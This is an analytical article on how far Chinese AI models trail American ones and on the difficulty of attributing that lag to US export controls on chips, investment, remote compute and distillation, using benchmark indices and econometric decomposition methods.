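# What has slowed Chinese AI: telling apart the effects of chips, talent, data and capital

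## Which inputs are restricted, and how far behind are Chinese models?

The strongest AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The next strongest come from China, where the leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai). Since October 2022, the US government has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting inputs they need. Chinese models trail American ones, usually by some months, but the restrictions may not be the reason, and analysts disagree about how much of the gap each one causes.

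Building a model takes four inputs. Compute is the processing power for training, testing and running it. Talent is the researchers and engineers. Data is what the model learns from: text, code, images and, increasingly, the answers of other models. Capital pays for everything else. A lever is a policy that restricts one of these inputs, and the American levers arrived in roughly this order:

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, requires licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. It also stops Americans from helping Chinese plants make such chips without a licence.
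- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits. Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to fall just under the first thresholds, and the new thresholds catch both.
- January 2025: Treasury Department rules take effect that ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies and oblige investors to report others.
- April 2025 to January 2026: The government first demands licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules, then in July 2025 agrees to grant them. In December President Trump says he will allow sales of the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case.
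- August to October 2026: Three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) move against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic renews its complaints about Chinese labs, and OpenAI publishes its first report on its own countermeasures. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists all of these as a single campaign.
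- November 2026: BIS extends its controls to remote access, meaning the renting of chips in data centres outside China.

The remote access rule is the newest restriction and the least familiar. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the terms. Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to any country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rating US rules use for chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is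 small compared with the clusters that train leading models. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

Compute is the most restricted input, with limits on buying chips, making them and now renting them. Talent is almost unrestricted, apart from the 2022 ban on helping Chinese chip plants. An input can also be scarce without being restricted, or much scarcer than the restrictions can explain. Capital is the clearest case. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to the summary of Stanford University's AI Index in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance,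 Report Finds* (2026). The Treasury's investment rules can hardly explain that gap, since they took effect only in January 2025 and bind only American investors.

The lag is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure, and the slowdown is the part of that lag caused by the controls. If Chinese models are seven months behind but would have been five months behind without the controls, the lag is seven months and the slowdown is two. We can estimate the lag from test scores, but we can't observe the slowdown because the world without controls never happened. The figures below are all lags.

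### Measuring the lag in months

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) is a poor yardstick. It covers one kind of skill, and it stops telling models apart once they all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Its statistical model comes from the theory of school examinations. Each AI model has an unknown capability $C$, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

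$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the unknowns at once to all the results it has, so that two models can get comparable scores even if they never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

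Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese model has lagged the leading American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

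On this definition, the lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, then drops. The average over all days is therefore larger than the lag measured only on the day of a big Chinese release, which is when most people measure it.

Epoch's seven-month figure uses data through December 2025. At that point, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, but several have since.

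### Four months or seven?

A later Epoch analysis covers early 2026, and it shows how much depends on the arithmetic. Strictly speaking it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading open models are Chinese and the American leaders are closed, so the two comparisons come out close, though not identical. (Alibaba keeps its best models closed. On 19 May 2026 it released Qwen3.7-Max, which scored higher than any open model of the time, so the Chinese lag was then a little shorter than the open-weight one.)

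Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found, the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months. It also trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. These two numbers don't obviously fit together. Epoch AI also found that the frontier, meaning the best score of any model at a given date, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace 8 points takes

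$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

and the interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6 to 9.4 months. Four months is not even inside it.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how catching up is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recomputes the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This test is generous, because an open model that is probably worse still counts as having caught up if the data can't rule it out. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference between six and 6.9 months is small given the rounding and the width of the interval.

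Fitting trend lines adds a smaller difference. The frontier moves in steps, because each record-setting model holds the record for some weeks before another beats it. Epoch draws its trend line through these models on their release dates, so between releases the line runs above the best model available. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came about every 53 days. A lag measured from the line should therefore be longer than one measured from the steps by around half that interval, or just under four weeks.

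Matching dates gives the time since the American frontier actually passed a given score, but the result can change sharply with the timing of releases. In April 2026, for instance, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days later. The models score 151.0 and 149.2 on Epoch's September figures, yet strict matching puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind and V4 Pro eight and a half. The lags differ so much because the American frontier stayed at about 150, between the two models' scores, from August to November 2025. A fitted line smooths out such plateaus. At 14 points a year, the 1.8-point difference between the models amounts to about a month and a half. However, this method assumes steady progress, so it would hide a real break in the trend.

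Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in. In the September scores, the average gap for January to May 2026 is closer to 9 points than 8, mainly because the American models' scores rose.

### Why a gap in per cent means little

One of the most quoted figures for the gap is a percentage rather than a number of months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, based on scores from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Caixin, the gap was between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. A year earlier, the gap was 0.4%.

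The 2.7% gap is about 40 points on Arena, which uses a rating like the one for chess players. Only differences in points are meaningful, because the zero point is a convention. If the scale started 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be 8%. On the usual chess formula, a 40-point lead means that voters prefer the American model in about 56% of contests. The American rating rose from about 1,406 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or seven to eight points a month, so 40 points is roughly equal to a little over five months of progress. Two data points are thin support for a rate, and Arena measures what users like, which is not quite the same as capability. The same scores are compatible with both the headline's "near-parity" and a lag of about five months.

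The gap can also shrink as a percentage while growing on another measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the Chinese shortfall fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. The drop followed the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which took first place in a ranking of agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out in many steps with little supervision). On the ECI, however, GLM-5.2 scored lower than another Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, had in May. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the American record in June, so the gap on the ECI grew slightly that month.

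### The models of 2026

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated capability with a simpler formula related to Epoch's. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI also puts the usual gap between the American and Chinese frontiers at eight months.

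DeepSeek's own published results imply a much shorter lag, with V4 Pro matching American models about two months old. The two sets of results differ mostly on tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4 Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, on mathematics contests with public questions, but it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps secret. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but they can't do so with questions they have never seen. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. Both facts favour the eight-month figure over the two-month one. However, the eight-month figure is only for DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had tested, but Kimi K2.6 scores higher on Epoch's index, and the lag might well have been shorter if measured with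 that model.

The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and seven days old respectively, ranked above it on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. The article's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

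The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used two indexes to measure how far Kimi K3 was behind. On the Artificial Analysis index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 if one compares fitted trend lines. The analyst attributes the difference to the content of the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of which is agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese labs have been strongest. People also choose that index's weights, whereas the ECI estimates from the data how much each benchmark reveals.

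scaling01 had only a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3, 155.5. Epoch later put it at 157.3. The revision leaves the 4.4 to 5.3 months untouched, because the model still falls between the same two record-setting American models. Here is what the later scores give for the day of Kimi K3's release, 16 July 2026, under different rules:

| Rule | American reference point | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
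| Count GPT-5.4 Pro as a tie, because the error ranges overlap | 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it as the leader | 2.8 |
| Find the date when the frontier rose above Kimi K3's score | 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| Divide the gap to Claude Fable 5 (5.2 points) by 14 points a year | none | 4.4 |
| Find the date when Epoch's trend line reached 157.3 | about 10 February 2026 | 5.1 |
| Find the release of the last record-setting American model that Kimi K3 beats | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 |

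Depending on the rule, the same model on the same index can be three months behind or more than five, even if everyone accepts the test results. Both figures are for the release day, when the lag is smallest. If no other Chinese model scored above 157.3 before Moonshot's next flagship came out in late October, the lag under the second rule had grown to about seven and a half months by then.

The lag also varies by field. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyberattack skills. In one task, models had to work through a simulated company network in 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. In another task, models had to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. The best American models achieved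 the most serious kind, full control over what code the target runs, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. These results are preliminary and rest on few tests, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. An index of office and coding work is therefore a poor guide to the lag in cyberattack skills.

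Other estimates from 2026 cover open models as a group. UK AISI put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated the lag at four months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, above GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so on this index the lag was under two months. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*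 (2026). Artificial Analysis updates the tests in its index from time to time, so the October and December gaps may not be on quite the same scale. A widening gap is still plausible, because American labs kept releasing models while Moonshot's stayed the same.

The broad measures and the government tests mostly put the 2026 Chinese models four to eight months behind. The estimates in weeks come from release days and an index that leans towards coding and agents. Some signs suggest the lag has narrowed since 2024, but a change of one or two months is smaller than the difference between reasonable ways of measuring it.

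### What the scores leave out

All these measures compare models that are public or that outsiders have at least tested. American labs sometimes delay releasing their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The first public model to reach that score was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, about two months after Anthropic's staff got access. The lag between the labs' internal models is the public lag, plus the time American labs hold a model before release, minus the time Chinese labs hold theirs. Outsiders don't know how long either group holds its models. scaling01 suspects that longer safety testing in the US adds about a month.

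An unreleased model does not change a backward-looking lag, such as those in the table, as long as the Chinese model is still well short of it, but it does affect the forward-looking lag, which is the time until Chinese labs reach what the leaders have today. By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Such forecasts assume that the trend will continue, while new controls are meant to slow it.

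Distillation distorts the scores in the other direction, making the lag look shorter than it is. A model that has learned from a stronger model's answers may do well on the skills that benchmarks test and less well elsewhere. Nobody outside the labs knows how large this effect is, and it is hard to separate from ordinary tuning towards public tests. Epoch AI warned that its four-month figure probably understates the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, whatever the cause.

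A benchmark score also doesn't depend on how many people a company can serve. A benchmark run needs one copy of the model for a few hours, while a commercial service or a large team of AI agents needs thousands of copies running at once. A country with fewer and slower chips can therefore match a rival's score but do far less with the model. Some models also need more processing to reach a given score. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

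## Why can the cause not be read off the gap?

A lag of four to eight months is consistent with the export controls having slowed Chinese labs a great deal or hardly at all. The labs might have trailed by six months anyway, because they started later and have less money to spend. Or, with as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, they might now be level or even ahead. Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations fit the same lag, so measuring it more precisely doesn't help anyone choose between them.

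In early 2025, DeepSeek's models scored close to the leading American models on many tests, and analysts drew different conclusions about US export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributed part of DeepSeek's success to failures in how the US had implemented earlier controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that chip controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models, because Chinese and American benchmark scores were fairly even.

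Similar scores show that Chinese labs were not far behind American labs, but they are not enough to conclude that the controls did little, as AI Frontiers and many others do. That conclusion requires comparing Chinese labs with how they would have done without the controls. The same essay makes this kind of comparison for chipmaking, though its account is open to dispute. In 2019, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. The essay argues that without the block, SMIC would have bought many such machines and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips.

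### What happens when one input runs short

A lab's rate of progress $g$ depends on its inputs:

$$g = A \cdot F(C, T, D, M)$$

Here $C$ is compute, $T$ is talent, $D$ is data and $M$ is capital. $F$ is the rule for combining them, and $A$ covers everything else, such as good management. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a function of this kind with two inputs, computing hardware and researchers, and an unobservable $A$. Any error in measuring the inputs therefore ends up in the estimate of $A$. For example, if a Chinese lab has more chips than outsiders think, it will look unusually well run.

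Capital mostly works by buying the other three inputs, so the interesting question is how those three combine. For two of them, a common choice is

$$F = \left(\gamma\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Take a lab with one unit of each input, equal weights and therefore an output of 1. Suppose it loses half its compute, then doubles its talent to make up for the loss:

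| How compute and talent combine | Output with half the compute | Output with half the compute and twice the talent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the inputs are good substitutes, extra researchers can more than make up for the missing chips. If they are perfect complements, the scarcest input limits output and extra researchers add nothing. *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the complements view and calls AI systems "only as strong as their weakest input". It also counts energy, data and the supply of engineers as Chinese strengths. On a strict weakest-link view, those strengths do nothing for a lab short of chips. Anyone who expects China's engineers to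 make up for the chip controls is assuming a fairly high elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, usually without saying so.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best attempt to measure $\sigma$, but it gave two opposite answers. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Labs that can easily swap one for the other should have shifted strongly towards compute, so the paper estimated $\sigma$ from the size of the shift. One estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

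However, larger models also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which they calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the lab's own models. The estimate of $\sigma$ then fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies near-perfect complements. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu made this assumption because the only ratio they had was OpenAI's for 2024. It fixes the number of experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treats strong complementarity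 between experimental compute and research labour as something that "could be" true.

The value of good research can also depend on how much compute a lab has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An invention like the transformer is therefore worth more to a lab that has the compute for large training runs. Most of the later improvements they tested gave about the same saving at every size, and their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so it's unclear how far this applies to current research. Where it does apply, a chip shortage also reduces what talented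 researchers can contribute, so the lag can't be divided into fixed shares for chips and talent.

### Three questions that sound alike

Debates about the controls tend to run together three questions:

- Which input is binding now? This is the input whose increase would raise progress most from where Chinese labs stand today.
- How much of the past lag did a given lever cause? Answering this means comparing what happened with a history in which the lever never existed.
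- What would happen if the US lifted the lever? This compares two futures, both of which start from today.

A restriction's effect on the gap so far can be completely different from the effect of lifting it. The remote access rule of November 2026 can't have caused any of the lag that analysts measured that summer, but lifting it might still make a difference in 2027. If AI Frontiers is right about SMIC, the ban on selling lithography machines has set China's chip industry back a great deal since 2019, but lifting it now would not give SMIC back the years of practice it missed.

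If inputs are complements and chips are the binding one, lifting the US chip controls would speed up progress only until the next-scarcest input started to bind, which might happen almost at once. A lab founder who complains about chips is telling us, if he is honest, which input is binding, but not how many months of delay the controls have caused or how many months his lab would gain without them.

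### An invented example with two levers

Suppose the US has two policies, chip controls and barriers to distillation, and that someone could observe China's lag with neither policy, with each one alone, and with both. The numbers are invented.

| Levers in force | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Chip controls only | 7 |
| Distillation barriers only | 5 |
| Both | 12 |

The two levers together add 8 months. Chip controls add 3 months if they come first (from 4 to 7) but 7 months if they come last (from 5 to 12). Distillation barriers add 1 month if they come first and 5 if they come last. The levers' separate effects of 3 and 1 make only 4 months, so another 4 exist only because both levers are in force. This is the interaction:

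$$12 - 7 - 5 + 4 = 4$$

An interaction like this could arise because a lab can work around either restriction alone, but not both together. A lab that is short of chips can save compute by learning from an American model's answers, and one that can't get those answers can use its own compute to generate training data.

Real levers could also overlap. Suppose compute and data were perfect complements, and compute were the scarcer of the two. The lag with both chip controls and distillation barriers might then be 7 months, the same as with chip controls alone, so the barriers would add nothing. Lifting the chip controls would shorten the lag by only 2 months, because the lack of data would still keep the labs 5 months behind.

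The elasticity $\sigma$ determines which of these cases applies, at least if the lag in months grows in proportion to the logarithm of the shortfall in $F$, as it roughly does when inputs grow by a steady percentage each year. The effects of two levers on different inputs then reinforce each other if $\sigma$ is above 1, add up if it equals 1, and overlap if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates, one above 1 and one below, and both concern compute and labour, not compute and data. Even the sign of the interaction is therefore uncertain.

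How should one divide the 8 months between the two levers? A historian who follows the actual order of events, with chip controls in 2022 and the push against distillation in 2026, would assign 3 months to chips and 5 to distillation. If the same policies had arrived in the opposite order, the split would be 7 and 1. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the levers could have arrived. If $L(S)$ is the lag when the set of levers $S$ is in force, and there are $n$ levers in all, then the share of lever $i$ is

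$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[L(S \cup \{i\}) - L(S)\Big]$$

With two levers, this is simply the average of coming first and coming last:

$$\phi_{\text{chips}} = \frac{3+7}{2} = 5 \qquad \phi_{\text{distillation}} = \frac{1+5}{2} = 3$$

Each lever gets the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, developed the version economists use, originally to break down inequality. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain why the split is fair: the shares add up to the total, the order of the causes makes no difference, and a cause that never changes the outcome gets zero. It is the only rule that has these three properties and is also linear, which means, for example, that converting the lag from months to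 weeks leaves the proportions unchanged.

AI researchers already use the method to estimate how much of past progress came from more compute and how much from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes 30% to 55% of the improvement in image recognition to compute. The method was necessary because the paper's model is nonlinear, so the shares can't be read from its coefficients. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to compute. These ranges are wide even though both studies had far more data than anyone has on export controls, so estimates for China would probably be even less certain.

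A lever's Shapley share doesn't predict how much the lag would shrink if a government removed that lever. In the example, the lag is 12 months with both levers in force. Lifting the chip controls would cut it by 7 months, to 5, although their share is only 5 months. Lifting the distillation barriers would cut it by 5 months, although their share is only 3. The shares are too low because they average in cases where the other lever is absent and each lever adds less to the lag, whereas in reality both are present. The two reductions also can't be added together, because they sum to 12 months and the levers together add only 8 months to the lag.

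The shares also depend on what counts as one lever. Suppose the chip controls consist of a rule on buying chips and a rule on renting them, and neither has any effect without the other. Counting them as two levers raises their combined Shapley value to about 5.7 months and leaves 2.3 for distillation, though the four lags in the table are unchanged. Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value to groups restores the split of 5 months for chip controls and 3 for distillation, but someone has to decide what the groups are.

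### One country and no control group

The example assumes we know all four lags, but in reality we can observe only one. Five levers (on chips, chipmaking tools, remote access, investment and distillation), each either used or not, give 32 combinations, so we would have to estimate the other 31 lags.

A drug trial solves this problem by leaving some patients untreated, but the export controls apply to all of China. The usual method for a single treated country is a synthetic control. The researcher looks for a weighted mix of untreated countries that closely matched the treated one before the policy, then uses the mix's later path to estimate what would have happened without the policy. This assumes that the match would otherwise have lasted and that the policy didn't affect the countries in the mix.

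Both assumptions are doubtful here. Hardly any other country has a lab near the frontier, and there is little history from before the controls to match, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls. The controls also affect other countries, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Shanghai may go to a lab in Paris or California. And because the lag is measured against the US, it changes if the controls help or hurt American labs, even if Chinese progress stays the same. The controls do affect American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that when the US put Chinese customers on its export-control lists, their American suppliers lost 2.5% of their share value, or $130 billion in total, and later had lower revenue and fewer employees.

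An alternative is to compare Chinese firms with each other. Some are more exposed to a control than others, and the researcher checks whether the more exposed firms changed more. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in exposed firms}) - (\text{change in unexposed firms})$$

It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the control both groups would have changed by the same amount.

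*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good comparison to study how export controls affect Chinese firms. In 2006 BIS published a draft rule restricting 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China. After public comments it dropped 18 of them, and the final rule of 2007 covered the other 59. The paper compares firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the US and by 55.4% from all countries, so other suppliers only partly replaced the lost US imports. But these firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among domestic suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

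The results were less certain under other methods. When Liu and colleagues paired each exposed firm with a similar unexposed one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. When they used a hybrid of difference-in-differences and synthetic control, the effects were similar in size, but many were no longer significant, probably because the method could use far fewer firms.

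*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study of a different export control, found the opposite. It examined the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence, by matching Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it. Being listed cut a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The two studies could both be right. The 2007 rule made certain goods hard to get, and firms could respond by developing replacements, while the Entity List also deters a firm's American research partners. But anyone asking whether export controls slow Chinese innovation could find support for either answer.

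Neither result carries over directly to AI models. Patents don't measure capability, and in Liu and colleagues' study the exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4% even as their patenting rose. Comparisons within China also miss anything that affects all firms alike. If chip controls raise the price of compute equally for every lab, a comparison of exposed and unexposed labs will show no effect. Comparisons can also overstate the harm if unexposed firms gain the customers that exposed firms lose. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found that sanctions hurt both the targeted Chinese firms and the firms downstream of them, while firms upstream became more productive and more inventive. Estimating the effect on the whole country would require adding up all of these effects, which no comparison between groups of firms does.

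### Levers that move together, and for a reason

The October 2022 rule restricted chips, chipmaking tools and help from American engineers on the same day. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how the US strengthened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, each time closing loopholes and further restricting chipmaking tools. If Chinese progress slows after several restrictions are imposed together, the slowdown alone doesn't show which of them was responsible.

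When levers move on different dates, an event study can help by comparing an outcome shortly before and shortly after each date. It assumes that nobody acted on the news beforehand, that nothing else relevant happened in that window, and that the effect shows up before the window closes. Share prices suit this method because they react within days, and Crosignani and colleagues used it to measure the suppliers' losses. They also had to rule out the effects of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. Because tariffs hit whole industries and the export-control lists name particular customers, they compared suppliers with other firms of similar size in the same industry. Differences in exposure between labs could separate the parts of the October 2022 package in much the same way, but only if some labs are exposed to one part and not to the others. For example, limits on lithography machines don't affect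 a lab that rents all its compute abroad.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, applied an event study to AI. They counted how often developers copied ("forked") software projects on GitHub in the five weeks around the American CHIPS Act and around each of three rounds of chip controls. Among projects related to language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for developers in China and by 0.012 for those in the US. They also compared these projects with other kinds of software, to filter out general changes in how active each country's developers were.

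This clever design shows how hard the assumptions are to meet. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, three and a half weeks after the last of the four dates, and a famous Chinese model would make Chinese developers copy more AI software with or without export controls. Jin and colleagues also infer a developer's country from the time of day, so they probably count many Europeans as Chinese. Finally, copying more software doesn't mean that developers are building better models.

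A harder problem is that the US may tighten controls because Chinese models are improving. Suppose Washington adds a new rule whenever the lag drops below six months, and each rule makes the lag longer than it would have been. Strict rules and short lags would still tend to appear together, so a simple correlation would make controls seem to help China. The Brookings argument that controls may accelerate Chinese AI could be right, but a strong Chinese model would also follow a series of stricter rules in this example, where the rules slow China down.

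Cao and colleagues faced the same difficulty with individual firms. Before the Entity List expanded in 2018, the firms that were later added to it were already filing many more patents than other Chinese firms. The researchers matched each listed firm with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent record, and checked that the two groups had followed parallel trends before the expansion. This assumes that officials chose their targets for reasons visible in the patent record. If officials acted on intelligence about what a firm was about to achieve, the two groups could have diverged afterwards even without the listing.

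Comparing the targeted categories with the 18 that were dropped is more convincing. This comparison assumes that the reasons for dropping those 18 had nothing to do with how the firms importing them would have developed. BIS chose categories by their military usefulness, how much the US exported and whether other countries sold the same thing. These criteria aren't random, but none obviously predicts a firm's future patents.

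### Stockpiles and old chips

Buyers who expect a rule can stock up before it takes effect. Imports are then unusually high just before the rule and unusually low just after it, so the fall in imports overstates the fall in what firms can use. The stockpile also delays any effect on models, so a researcher who measures capability in the first year may find none.

Firms may have stockpiled in this way before the 2007 rule. Exposed firms' imports of the restricted goods drifted upwards beforehand, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the firms may have been anticipating the rule. They point out that an upward trend works against the fall they found. This is true of an ordinary trend, but stockpiling would exaggerate the fall, because firms that buy early need less later. Their year-by-year comparison also uses 2006 as its base, and the draft rule came out in July that year, so early buying may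 have raised the base. Stockpiling can't explain a fall that lasted for years, but it may have made the first year look worse than it was.

The remedy is an event study that starts when buyers first heard of the rule instead of when it took effect. The researcher has to know that date, but leaks and rumours mean it is often a guess. Buyers may also hide what they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners a reason to be more secretive about their large computing clusters, especially if they contained smuggled chips. The paper's count of Chinese systems dipped in 2021 and 2022 but recovered in 2024, so secrecy probably did limited damage to its dataset.

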